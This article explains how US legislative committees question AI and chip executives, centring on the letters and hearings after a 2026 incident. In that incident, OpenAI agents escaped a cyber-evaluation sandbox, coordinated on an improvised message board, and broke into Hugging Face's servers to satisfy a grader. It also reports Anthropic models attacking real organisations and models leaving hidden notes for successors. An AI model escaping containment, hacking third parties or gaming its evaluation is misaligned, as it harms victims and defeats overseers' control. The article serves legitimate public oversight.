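# Testimony by technology executives before legislatures on AI risks

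## How legislative hearings work and why AI executives are called to them

A legislative hearing is a recorded session, usually public, in which a committee of legislators questions witnesses. Legislators use hearings to gather facts for new laws and to investigate things that have gone wrong. Since May 2023, committees of the United States Congress have questioned the heads of AI companies and of their chip suppliers about what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and what the companies will do about those risks.

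### Committees and who controls them

A committee is a small group of legislators to which the full chamber assigns one field of policy. Congress has no committee devoted to AI, so AI executives appear before committees responsible for other fields, sometimes unexpected ones. Nvidia, whose chips train and run many of the largest AI models, answers to the Senate Banking Committee because that committee handles export controls. According to the *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, a committee cannot compel testimony on matters outside the field its chamber gave it. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court held that a committee with a mandate to investigate lobbying had no power over a witness who had sought only to sway public opinion.

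The chair comes from the majority party and has the main say over a hearing's subject, date and witness list. The ranking member, who is the senior member of the minority, can invite people and complain if they don't come, but can do little else. For example, Ranking Member Elizabeth Warren invited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to the Senate Banking Committee's AI hearing in June 2026, and he replied by letter, "I am unable to attend" (NVIDIA, 2026). *AI and the American Dream* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), the committee's notice, lists witnesses from a technology trade association, two think tanks and a research institute, none of whom worked for an AI developer or a chip maker.

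Under House rules, the minority is entitled, on request, to a further day of hearings with witnesses of its own choosing (*House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*). A chief executive can still decline to appear. When House Democrats wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath in August 2026, they depended on the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026).

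### From invitation to printed record

Committees prefer to invite witnesses rather than subpoena them (legally order them to appear or hand over documents), because many people comply with a request and a fight over a subpoena takes time. A witness who accepts submits a written statement. House committees often want it 24 to 48 hours before the hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). Members can object to printing a late statement in the record, but that is a slight penalty.

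The chair speaks first, then the ranking member. In an investigation, the chair's opening statement also has a legal use, because it defines the subject and so establishes which questions are pertinent. But much of the statement is argument. At the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing of 8 May 2025, printed as *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Chairman Ted Cruz argued for light regulation and against the previous administration's AI rules before any witness spoke.

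Witnesses have no right to an opening statement, but committees nearly always allow one. Warren's invitation to Huang, posted on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, mentions an allotment of five minutes per witness. That is enough time for just a summary, so anyone who has only watched the video has missed most of what a witness put forward. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who testified in September 2026, published the text of his five-minute talk with a link to his full written testimony in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026).

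Members then question the witnesses in timed turns. Under House rules, each member has five minutes for each witness. In practice, members usually get five minutes for the whole panel, although a committee may let chosen members or staff ask questions for up to 30 minutes a side. The record of the May 2025 hearing lists 22 senators present and four witnesses: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. At five minutes per senator, questioning would take 110 minutes, or less than half an hour per witness, including the time the senators spend talking. A witness can use up much of that time by giving long, pleasant answers.

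A witness may bring a lawyer, but House rules limit the lawyer to advising on constitutional rights. The rules of one Senate investigations subcommittee bar the lawyer from coaching the witness or answering in the witness's place. Witnesses are protected against self-incrimination but, unlike defendants in a criminal trial, have no right to cross-examine other witnesses.

After the hearing, members can send written questions, called questions for the record, which the committee prints with the answers. These questions get less attention than they deserve. Nine senators sent Altman written questions after the May 2025 hearing, including three (Roger Wicker, Marsha Blackburn and Tammy Baldwin) who are not on the list of those present. The four witnesses' replies begin on page 83 of the printed volume and run past page 118. An executive answering in writing has staff and time, so "I would have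 to check" is a poor excuse, but lawyers also have time to polish the answers. The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* notes that House committees generally print their transcripts but are not required to.

### Letters, briefings, closed interviews and subpoenas

Hearings are the visible part of how Congress gathers information. The Congressional Research Service calls staff contacts and voluntary document and briefing requests the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations. Hearings, briefings and document requests differ in what record they leave for the public to read.

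| Format | Public? | Recorded? | Sworn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Usually | Yes, with a transcript that committees generally print | Often; the chair or the committee's rules decide |
| Letter with questions | If the sender or the company publishes it | The letter and any reply are the record | No |
| Briefing | No | No public record | No |
| Transcribed interview | Closed, but the committee may release the transcript | Word for word, sometimes on video | Usually not |
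| Deposition | Closed, but the committee may release the transcript | Yes | Yes |
| Subpoena for documents | Only if the committee publishes what it receives | The documents are the record | No oath, but a legal duty to produce them |

A letter is the easiest of these to use. Any member of either party can send one, and the recipient doesn't have to answer. OpenAI received several after the July 2026 disclosure that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had left a test environment and broken into the company Hugging Face. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that senators of both parties sent separate queries.

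Companies talk most freely in briefings. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House Homeland Security Committee staff a classified briefing on new models with strong hacking skills. One was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had withheld from public release because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. The meetings are publicly known because a committee aide described them to a reporter for Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Closing such briefings to the public makes sense, because a company can't safely explain in public how its model breaks into computer systems. But without a transcript, people who weren't there can't later hold the company to what it told the staff.

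A transcribed interview is more formal than a briefing but less formal than a trial deposition. *Oversight Risks Behind Closed Doors* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes closed sessions in which the majority and minority take turns of about an hour each and can go through documents with the witness. Attendance is formally voluntary, though the chair may compel a witness who refuses. Witnesses generally take no oath, but a false statement can still be a crime. Jensen Huang, however, was under oath for his interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The interview lasted nearly 12 hours and its transcript filled 253 pages, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). His public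 Senate hearing two days later lasted a little over three hours, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang testimony live updates* (2026).

A deposition is similar to an interview but compulsory. In the Congress that began in January 2025, the House let almost all its standing committees take depositions, and members can leave the questioning to staff lawyers. *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), by the law firm Covington, notes that many private witnesses choose a voluntary interview instead, but that the deposition rules still matter when they negotiate its terms.

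A committee can subpoena documents to see what the company wrote at the time, before anyone was preparing for questions. In 1927, the Supreme Court explained why such a power is needed: "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete."

### Four terms that recur in AI testimony

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when Altman first testified in 2023, but it is now far behind the most capable models.

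An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, run by the developer or by outsiders. Evaluations can go wrong. The Hugging Face break-in grew out of a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents.

A safety framework is a company's published policy that sets the safeguards required at each level of model capability. For instance, if tests suggest that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the framework specifies which protections must be in place before release. Companies write these frameworks themselves and can revise them. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023.

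A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to keep. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and a group of technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and leaves open whether the steps should become law. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Senator Brian Schatz asked whether companies heading for enormous stock market listings would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

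### What executives know that others do not

The company that built a new model is the first to know much of what a legislature would want to know about it. Outsiders cannot test the model without access to it. They see the evaluation results that the developer chooses to publish, and they hear of an accident when the developer reports it, a victim notices it or somebody leaks the information.

That last route can be slow. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board for one another. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet, according to the Reuters report that Irwin (2026) quotes in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. At a hearing later that month, Senator Andy Kim concluded that policymakers do not know how many such incidents there are, because many may never become public.

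Altman had declined to attend that hearing, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley, but the committee still got quite far without OpenAI. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes detailed testimony on the break-in from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It also reports a warning from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another testing group, that models already deceive people knowingly while pursuing other goals. But neither witness could answer for OpenAI's decisions or make promises on its behalf.

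The most senior witness is not always the best informed. Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times in the House interview, by the committees' count. For technical detail, a committee may do better with the person who runs the tests. In December 2025, Anthropic's witness before a House panel was Logan Graham, the head of its team for probing dangerous capabilities. But a chief executive has the authority to delay a release or open the logs, which makes their commitment to do so worth having on the record.

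Congress could also require developers to report some of this information routinely. A bill that Senator Mark Warner brought to the Senate floor on 29 September 2026 would require frontier developers to give a federal board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and blocked it, so Congress still has to ask for much of the information it wants.

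### The main appearances, 2023 to 2026

The list covers the main hearings and one closed interview but not briefings, which are far more frequent. OpenAI told Axios that its April 2026 session was one of several with congressional committees that week.

- 16 May 2023: Altman testifies to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, with an IBM executive and the researcher Gary Marcus.
- 25 July 2023: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, testifies to the same subcommittee.
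- 8 May 2025: Altman, Su, Intrator and Smith testify to the Senate Commerce Committee.
- 25 June 2025: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testifies to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.
- 17 December 2025: Graham testifies for Anthropic to a House Homeland Security panel.
- 11 June 2026: the Senate Banking Committee holds its AI hearing without Huang.
- September 2026: Altman and Amodei decide to skip an Australian Senate inquiry, though Anthropic asks for another date, as Stan (2026) reports in *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*.
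- 30 September 2026: Hawley's Senate Homeland Security subcommittee holds its hearing on AI agents without Altman.
- 1 December 2026: Huang answers two House committees in a closed interview.
- 3 December 2026: Huang testifies in public to the Senate Banking Committee.

### Three questions to put to any testimony

Readers can assess testimony by asking what the witness disclosed that the committee did not already know, what the witness promised and by when, and which answers someone else could check. An answer is checkable if the witness names a number, date, document or act that others can later confirm or refute.

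Huang's testimony on 3 December included an admission, a promise and a statement of belief. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports his admission to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he promised that the company's chief security officer would report directly to him, and a committee can find out in a few months whether that happened. He also wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them to China. To refute that, a committee would have to show what people at Nvidia believed at the time of each sale, and what Huang thought they had believed.

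## Asking in writing first: the letters to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident

A good reply to a letter establishes dates and names before a hearing, so that legislators don't have to use their five-minute turns to ask about them. Between July and October 2026, legislators sent OpenAI at least six letters about the Hugging Face incident. They learned a lot about the break-in, mostly from a report that OpenAI had already promised to publish, but much less about how often similar incidents had happened before.

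### What happened in July 2026

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an isolated environment and with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that agents got out onto the internet from 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for material that would help them pass the test. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to figures that Casar (2026) took from the published investigations, about 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging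 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that most of them already had the correct answer and wrongly believed that the grader would require more.

OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes in May, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion and suspected an AI agent. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day. By the time OpenAI noticed the activity, Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it, according to Reuters reporting in Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*.

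### A briefing request, then 23 questions

Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its ranking Democrat, sent the first letter on 31 July, asking Altman for a briefing. The letter, posted by the House Homeland Security Democrats (2026), has no numbered questions and no deadline. Besides the break-in, Ogles and Ramirez raised a problem that few others mentioned, which is that the guardrails on AI models can stop defenders from using those models to investigate an attack. A briefing suits that subject, and a company will find it harder to ignore a request from both parties. But outsiders can't tell what OpenAI told the subcommittee, if anything.

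Ten days later, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to Altman, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*. They asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the incident and to answer 23 questions by 24 August, though as members of the minority they could not compel it to do either.

The text published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) has 23 numbered questions with 33 lettered parts among them, and many of the parts contain more than one question. Some of the questions are very good. In question 1, the members asked when the agent began the test, when it reached the internet, when it got into Hugging Face, and whether OpenAI found out before or after Hugging Face did. In question 19, they quoted Altman's podcast remark that OpenAI "paused training" and asked whether it had paused all its models or just one prototype.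 On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused some aspects of training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). This was more exact than the podcast remark, though OpenAI may have intended to say it even if the members had not asked.

Other questions were easy for the company to evade. In question 7, the members asked what OpenAI was doing to prevent another incident, whether it would commit to guardrails that "guarantee" there would be none, and whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before those guardrails existed. A company could write a page about its prevention work and leave the other two parts unanswered.

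The members also said near the top that they were looking for "any potential negligence on the part of OpenAI" and wanted Congress to investigate its "culpability". They were entitled to say so, but any lawyer who read that paragraph would have wanted to review every answer before OpenAI sent it.

### What OpenAI sent back

OpenAI missed the deadline. On 26 August, it published its technical report and a long blog post. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a separate investigation the same day. Three investigators had spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Pacifici (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI replied to Casar and Matsui a week after the deadline, on 31 August according to Casar. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026)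 dates the reply to 2 September, the day Reuters reported on it, but both dates appear to refer to the same letter.

OpenAI did not send the logs. It told the members that its engineers were building a way to shut down AI systems automatically, that it would monitor its agents' tool use and steps more closely, and that it had made the internet harder to reach during safety tests. These details of its response come from the Reuters report, as summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *解决模型失控 OpenAI称正开发AI系统自动终止功能* (2026).

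OpenAI had already described the shutdown plan in its own report a few days earlier. Until shutdown is automatic, alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 30-minute limit is more useful to a committee than the plan, because after the next incident someone can ask when the alert went off and when the activity stopped.

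Casar wrote back on 2 September that the response was "insufficient". He listed nine matters OpenAI had left unanswered and set a new deadline of 15 September. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), his office linked to his letters and the companies' replies so anyone could compare the questions with the answers. Every office that sends a letter like this should do the same, because otherwise the public can't check the sender's claim that the reply was poor.

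Casar wrote that OpenAI let evaluations continue after both the 27 June and the 5 July alerts. OpenAI's report supports him on the first date, but on the second OpenAI took the system offline and resumed cyber evaluations two days later. The difference matters little to his argument, but it gives a company under pressure a small error to correct instead of answering the larger question.

### Ten questions and what came of them

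The answers below come from OpenAI's report and blog post of 26 August and from Casar's account of the reply. The numbers in brackets are those used in the August letter.

| What the members asked | What OpenAI said | Checkable? | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did agents reach the internet and Hugging Face, and when did OpenAI find out? (1) | Internet from 8 July; break-in from 11 to 13 July; OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July | Yes. Hugging Face has its own records | What data and credentials the agents kept, and where these went |
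| Which models took part, and what did each do? (2) | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which did most of it | Partly. Outsiders have tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but the other model has only the label "Internal Model 1" | The research model's real name and version |
| Did OpenAI tell the makers of the software about the flaws its models found? (16) | It reported one flaw to the software company JFrog on 6 July | Yes. JFrog can confirm it | Casar did not list this among the gaps |
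| How many times have models reached the internet without permission? (4) | A footnote mentions "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" | No. There is no number | The count |
| What instructions and scoring did the agents work under? (12) | A description, without the text | Only by someone with access to the originals | The exact wording |
| Has OpenAI shared information with law enforcement or any agency? (21) | It named none | No, though an agency could speak up | Whether any agency heard from OpenAI |
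| In which earlier tests were monitoring systems disconnected, as Reuters had reported? (8) | Nothing | No | Whether the report was right |
| How had OpenAI classified the models under its safety framework, when, and who decided? (11) | No level, date or name | No | All three |
| Has OpenAI identified every unauthorised action the models took? (18) | No assurance either way | No | What else the agents did |
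| Will OpenAI guarantee that this can't happen again? (7) | A plan of new controls, but no guarantee | The plan, item by item | Whether it will pursue self-improving AI before the controls exist |

OpenAI supplied dates, named one model and named the company it had warned. It gave no guarantee and did not say whether it had found everything. Members did not always get an answer even when they asked for a number. OpenAI did not provide the count of unauthorised internet access they requested in question 4. It also did not say, in response to question 13, how many times in the past year a model inside the company had overstepped its limits, or how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone.

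OpenAI did give figures in its blog post. It reported that before the incident its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and that 93% of the problems discussed on the message board came from those 198. The subject of a question therefore seems to have mattered more than its wording, since OpenAI gave figures for the incident it had decided to explain and withheld them for the rest.

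The wording of a request affects how much a reader can learn from a refusal. Readers can easily see when a company has skipped a request for a number. But a company that won't guarantee that no AI agent will ever escape again may just be honest, because no careful engineer would sign such a promise. The members could have asked which controls were already running and on what date the others would be. The phrase "every such instance" in question 15, about notes that models had left for later models to find, raises the same problem. The members sensibly limited that request to instances OpenAI was aware of, since a company can't list what it hasn't found. But it can say how many cases it knows of and how it searched for them.

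A second reason for caution about what the letter achieved is that in July, before Casar and Matsui wrote, OpenAI (2026) had promised a technical report "in the coming weeks". Most of the useful answers in the table come from that report and would presumably have been published without the letter. The letter's more distinctive product was the list of nine gaps, which could not have been so precise without 23 questions to compare with the published documents.

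### Answering by pointing to earlier publications

Much of OpenAI's reply consisted of references to other sources. According to Casar, the company pointed to a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August, the blog post, the METR and Redwood work, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog.

All three replies cite published sources, and a reader who doesn't check them could think the replies are equally complete. The references are enough for question 1, because the technical report gives the dates. They only partly answer question 12, because the members had asked for the agents' instructions and scoring "in detail", and the published reports describe both without reproducing them. The references don't answer the question about disconnected monitoring, because, as Casar pointed out, no OpenAI document describes, confirms or denies those cases.

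OpenAI wrote that the technical report focused on technical lessons and that the company was still reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents. Even a complete and accurate report of that kind could also leave several of the members' questions unanswered, because they were about people and decisions: who had warned the company, who had classified the models, and whom OpenAI had told.

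Members can make it harder for a company to skip questions unnoticed. They can ask it to reply under each question's number, to quote the sentence and give the page when it relies on a published document, and to write "we decline to answer", with a reason, when it declines. OpenAI could have ignored those instructions too, but the gaps would then have been visible in its reply, and Casar's staff would not have had to go through five or six documents to find them.

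### Why OpenAI might keep the logs

OpenAI had published a good deal without a legal order. It disclosed its role within a day of linking its agents to the break-in, and later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It admitted that a team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that the leaders handling the July alert had not understood what this meant. It also quarantined the research model and delayed some of its largest training runs. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting and independent assessment.

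OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly why it withheld the logs, so its reasons can only be inferred. Security is the easiest reason to defend, because the logs would contain other people's passwords and working attacks on real systems, including some that used previously unknown flaws. They may also contain private data from Hugging Face, which was the victim. However, Hugging Face's chief executive wanted the details released for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). There is also a reason to keep test instructions and scoring private, since some of the agents had used a public paper and code about the test to work out how to satisfy the grader.

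OpenAI also had legal reasons to be careful about what it released. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) had written that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law" and asked it to preserve its records. Later that month, Alabama subpoenaed documents, due by 14 September, according to Gizmodo (2026). Anything OpenAI released to satisfy Casar would also be available to every state investigator and anyone who wanted to sue.

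The commercial reasons are less respectable but probably just as real. CFO Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced in June that they had filed confidentially to go public. A company doesn't want newspapers to publish a count of past escapes while investors are deciding what it is worth. The agents' reasoning might also show competitors something about how OpenAI trains its models.

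Security is a good reason to withhold raw logs, but not to refuse to say how many times models had got onto the internet, what risk level OpenAI had assigned to them, or whether it had spoken to the authorities. OpenAI could have answered each of those questions in one line without helping an attacker. Legal and commercial caution could explain why it didn't, but a member of Congress has much less reason to defer to that than to security concerns.

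Casar and Matsui made refusal easier by asking only for public release. Other members have proposed more limited disclosure. When Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents from AI companies in 2025, he invited them to discuss a confidentiality agreement for sensitive material, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). In September 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models, ABC News reported. OpenAI could not have cited the danger of publishing the logs as a reason to refuse a request to let cleared staff read them in a closed room.

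### The same day's letter to Anthropic

On 10 August, Casar and Matsui, with 20 other Democrats, also wrote to Dario Amodei of Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told that it was not.

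The letter, also published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), has 17 questions, many of them nearly identical to those for OpenAI, so the two companies' answers can be compared. If both companies skipped the same question, the cause is unlikely to be one company's lawyers or the details of one incident.

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the day of the deadline, and gave more detail about its models' reasoning. One model, Mythos 5, "correctly identified" that its planned action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented all three incidents. Casar (2026) objected that nobody outside the company could test that claim without the logs, which Anthropic had also withheld.

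According to Casar, Anthropic failed to fully answer most of the questions. It met the deadline that OpenAI had missed, but its answers had many of the same gaps. Neither company said how many times in the past year an internal model had overstepped its limits, released the instructions its models had worked under, or addressed the guarantee or self-improving AI.

Question 16 to Anthropic worked better than most. The company had attributed the incidents to operational failures, saying its models had believed the internet was simulated. The members cited Anthropic's own research, which had found that models' stated reasoning often omits the factors that drive their behavior. They asked whether the company had tested the supposed belief in any other way, such as by rerunning the models under changed conditions. Anthropic replied that it had run such experiments but said very little about the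 results. Still, Casar now knew that the experiments existed and could ask for them specifically.

Casar's follow-up questions were better than those in the original letter, because a company can dispute what counts as a warning more easily than whether a log exists. In August, the members had asked whether anyone had warned Anthropic that it was at risk of such an incident. In September, Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July, including unexpected network traffic, whether network logs existed, and whose job it was to review them.

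Casar also used OpenAI's disclosures to press Anthropic, which would find it awkward to call a disclosure impossible when its closest rival had just made it. OpenAI had published a full technical report, so he asked whether Anthropic would publish one of comparable depth, and by what date. OpenAI had also quarantined its research model, so he asked what had become of Anthropic's.

### The Senate letters of 9 September

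By the time senators wrote, outside researchers had also found nearly 20,000 posts on the hijacked German website by agents calling themselves OpenAI. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and disclosed that it was "less monitorable" than earlier models.

Senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI seven questions, with answers due on 24 September. His letter (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026) shows how much a questioner gains from facts that the company did not supply. He asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents were using other websites, and could add that the researchers believed it had known by June. He also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had heard about the breaches, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The committee's records would show both. But his request for a list of "all incidents" and "all websites" left him in the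 same position as Casar and Matsui in August.

Citing the *New York Times*, Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood data on only a single week, and asked why the period was so limited. Casar's letter, sent a week earlier, gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Blumenthal's slip helps OpenAI, which could answer his question by correcting the number of days. His staff could have caught it by comparing the two letters.

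Hawley's letter carried more weight because he belongs to the majority and chairs a Homeland Security subcommittee. He opened a formal investigation, asked 16 questions and demanded a wide range of documents by 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that the documents included internal communications and the reasoning behind decisions by OpenAI's leaders. This was a better request than more questions about the events, which the technical report already covered, because Hawley wanted to know what managers had known when they let the tests continue.

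Hawley's main charge came from OpenAI's own report. He called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the agents' behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). The public knew this only because OpenAI had investigated itself and published the findings. Executives at other companies may have concluded that candour leads to investigation. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", so the company got little credit for what it had disclosed.

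OpenAI's public response to the senators was another reference to an earlier publication. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report". OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to Hawley's 16 questions, by 1 October or since, though it may have answered privately.

Hawley held his hearing, without Altman, on 30 September, a day before the answers were due, so even a complete, on-time reply could have arrived too late for senators to use. For written answers to shape a hearing, legislators need them a week or two beforehand, which leaves time to ask again where the answers are evasive.

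### The question about warnings

In question 6 of the August letter, the members asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company that it was at risk of such an incident. OpenAI's reply did not mention any warnings, and Casar did not include the question among the nine gaps he listed on 2 September.

By late October, the *New York Times* had reported that two employees warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, Casar and 19 other House Democrats cited the report in a new letter on 29 October and pointed out that OpenAI's August reply had left out the warnings.

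The members sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due on 13 November. Many were about three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information outside the company. The members asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. This would protect the people most likely to know when a written answer is incomplete.

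Alabama's attorney general had meanwhile asked for much the same information as question 6. He subpoenaed OpenAI for the names of anyone who had raised concerns about the model's training before the incident, and the company was legally obliged to respond.

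## Getting the executive to appear, and what an oath adds

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about warnings, while the House Democrats who asked in August had no subpoena. Congress can also compel private companies to testify and hand over documents, but it acts through its committees, which the majority controls.

A committee that wants to question a chief executive normally sends an invitation and then negotiates the date and terms. If the executive still won't come, the committee can accept a written reply or a private meeting instead, or it can issue a subpoena. If the executive ignores the subpoena, the committee can turn to prosecutors or a court. Congress seems to have rarely subpoenaed AI developers in 2026.

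### Invitations and refusals

An executive can decline an invitation to testify without breaking any law, because an invitation is not a summons. The contempt statute, *Refusal of witness to testify or produce papers* (U.S. Code, 2024), applies to people who fail to appear after "having been summoned" by Congress or one of its committees.

Jensen Huang's refusal in June had few consequences for him, because the invitation came from Elizabeth Warren, who could not follow it with a subpoena. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), she told the hearing that Huang had claimed there was no evidence of chip diversion but would "not show up here to repeat those claims under oath", implying that he was avoiding an oath. She asked David Feith, a former National Security Council official, about chips falling into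 the wrong hands, and he said senators should be "very worried". But Feith couldn't tell her what Nvidia knew about its customers.

Huang testified to the same committee in December. By then, Republicans wanted answers too. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes three Republican House chairmen who said in November that Nvidia's internal investigation and Huang's reinstatement as chief executive did "not erase the national security threats". A chief executive has more reason to accept an invitation to testify when the people inviting him could compel him to appear.

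Sam Altman, however, declined to appear at a hearing on 30 September, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley, who had opened an investigation into OpenAI three weeks earlier. OpenAI does not seem to have explained why in public, but its lawyers had an obvious reason for caution, since anything Altman told senators could have helped the other side in a lawsuit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued the company over the break-in the day before the hearing, as Liu reported. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

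Hawley also said that OpenAI had agreed to answer lawmakers' questions in writing, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to Skip Congressional Hearing* (Jha, 2026). The terms of that offer do not appear to be public. Written answers can hold far more detail than a five-minute exchange, but a senator can't interrupt to ask for clarification.

### Accepting a substitute

In late 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to testify, but Logan Graham, who runs the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, appeared instead. The committee had written to Amodei after hackers linked to China used a commercial AI system to carry out most of a cyberattack. Briefly's *Anthropic CEO called to testify before Congress about Chinese AI cyberattack* reports that the committee also asked for the heads of Google Cloud and of the security company Quantum Xchange. The members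 wanted to know how foreign governments could use AI tools in attacks and how defenders could use them. Graham was probably a better witness on those questions than Amodei would have been, but Amodei would have been better at explaining why Anthropic had released a particular model.

A substitute from outside the company can answer even less. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists a Google vice president and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, among the witnesses on 4 June 2026. Such a director can describe what the body's members generally do, but can't promise that one of them will delay a release.

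Warren ran into this problem a week later. She asked Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, whether he would support a government bailout of AI companies. He replied that he hadn't seen a particular proposal but was "happy to take it back". Before accepting a substitute, a committee should ask which subjects that person can speak about for the company, and get the company to agree to a date for answering any questions the witness has to refer back to it.

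### What executives told legislators in private

Executives who stayed away from hearings still met with legislators. Amodei was due to discuss AI policy privately with the Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 February 2026, according to Rabello's *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate Banking GOP on Tuesday* (2026). Altman met Speaker Mike Johnson in June, and Johnson called the meeting very good and productive, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (2026).

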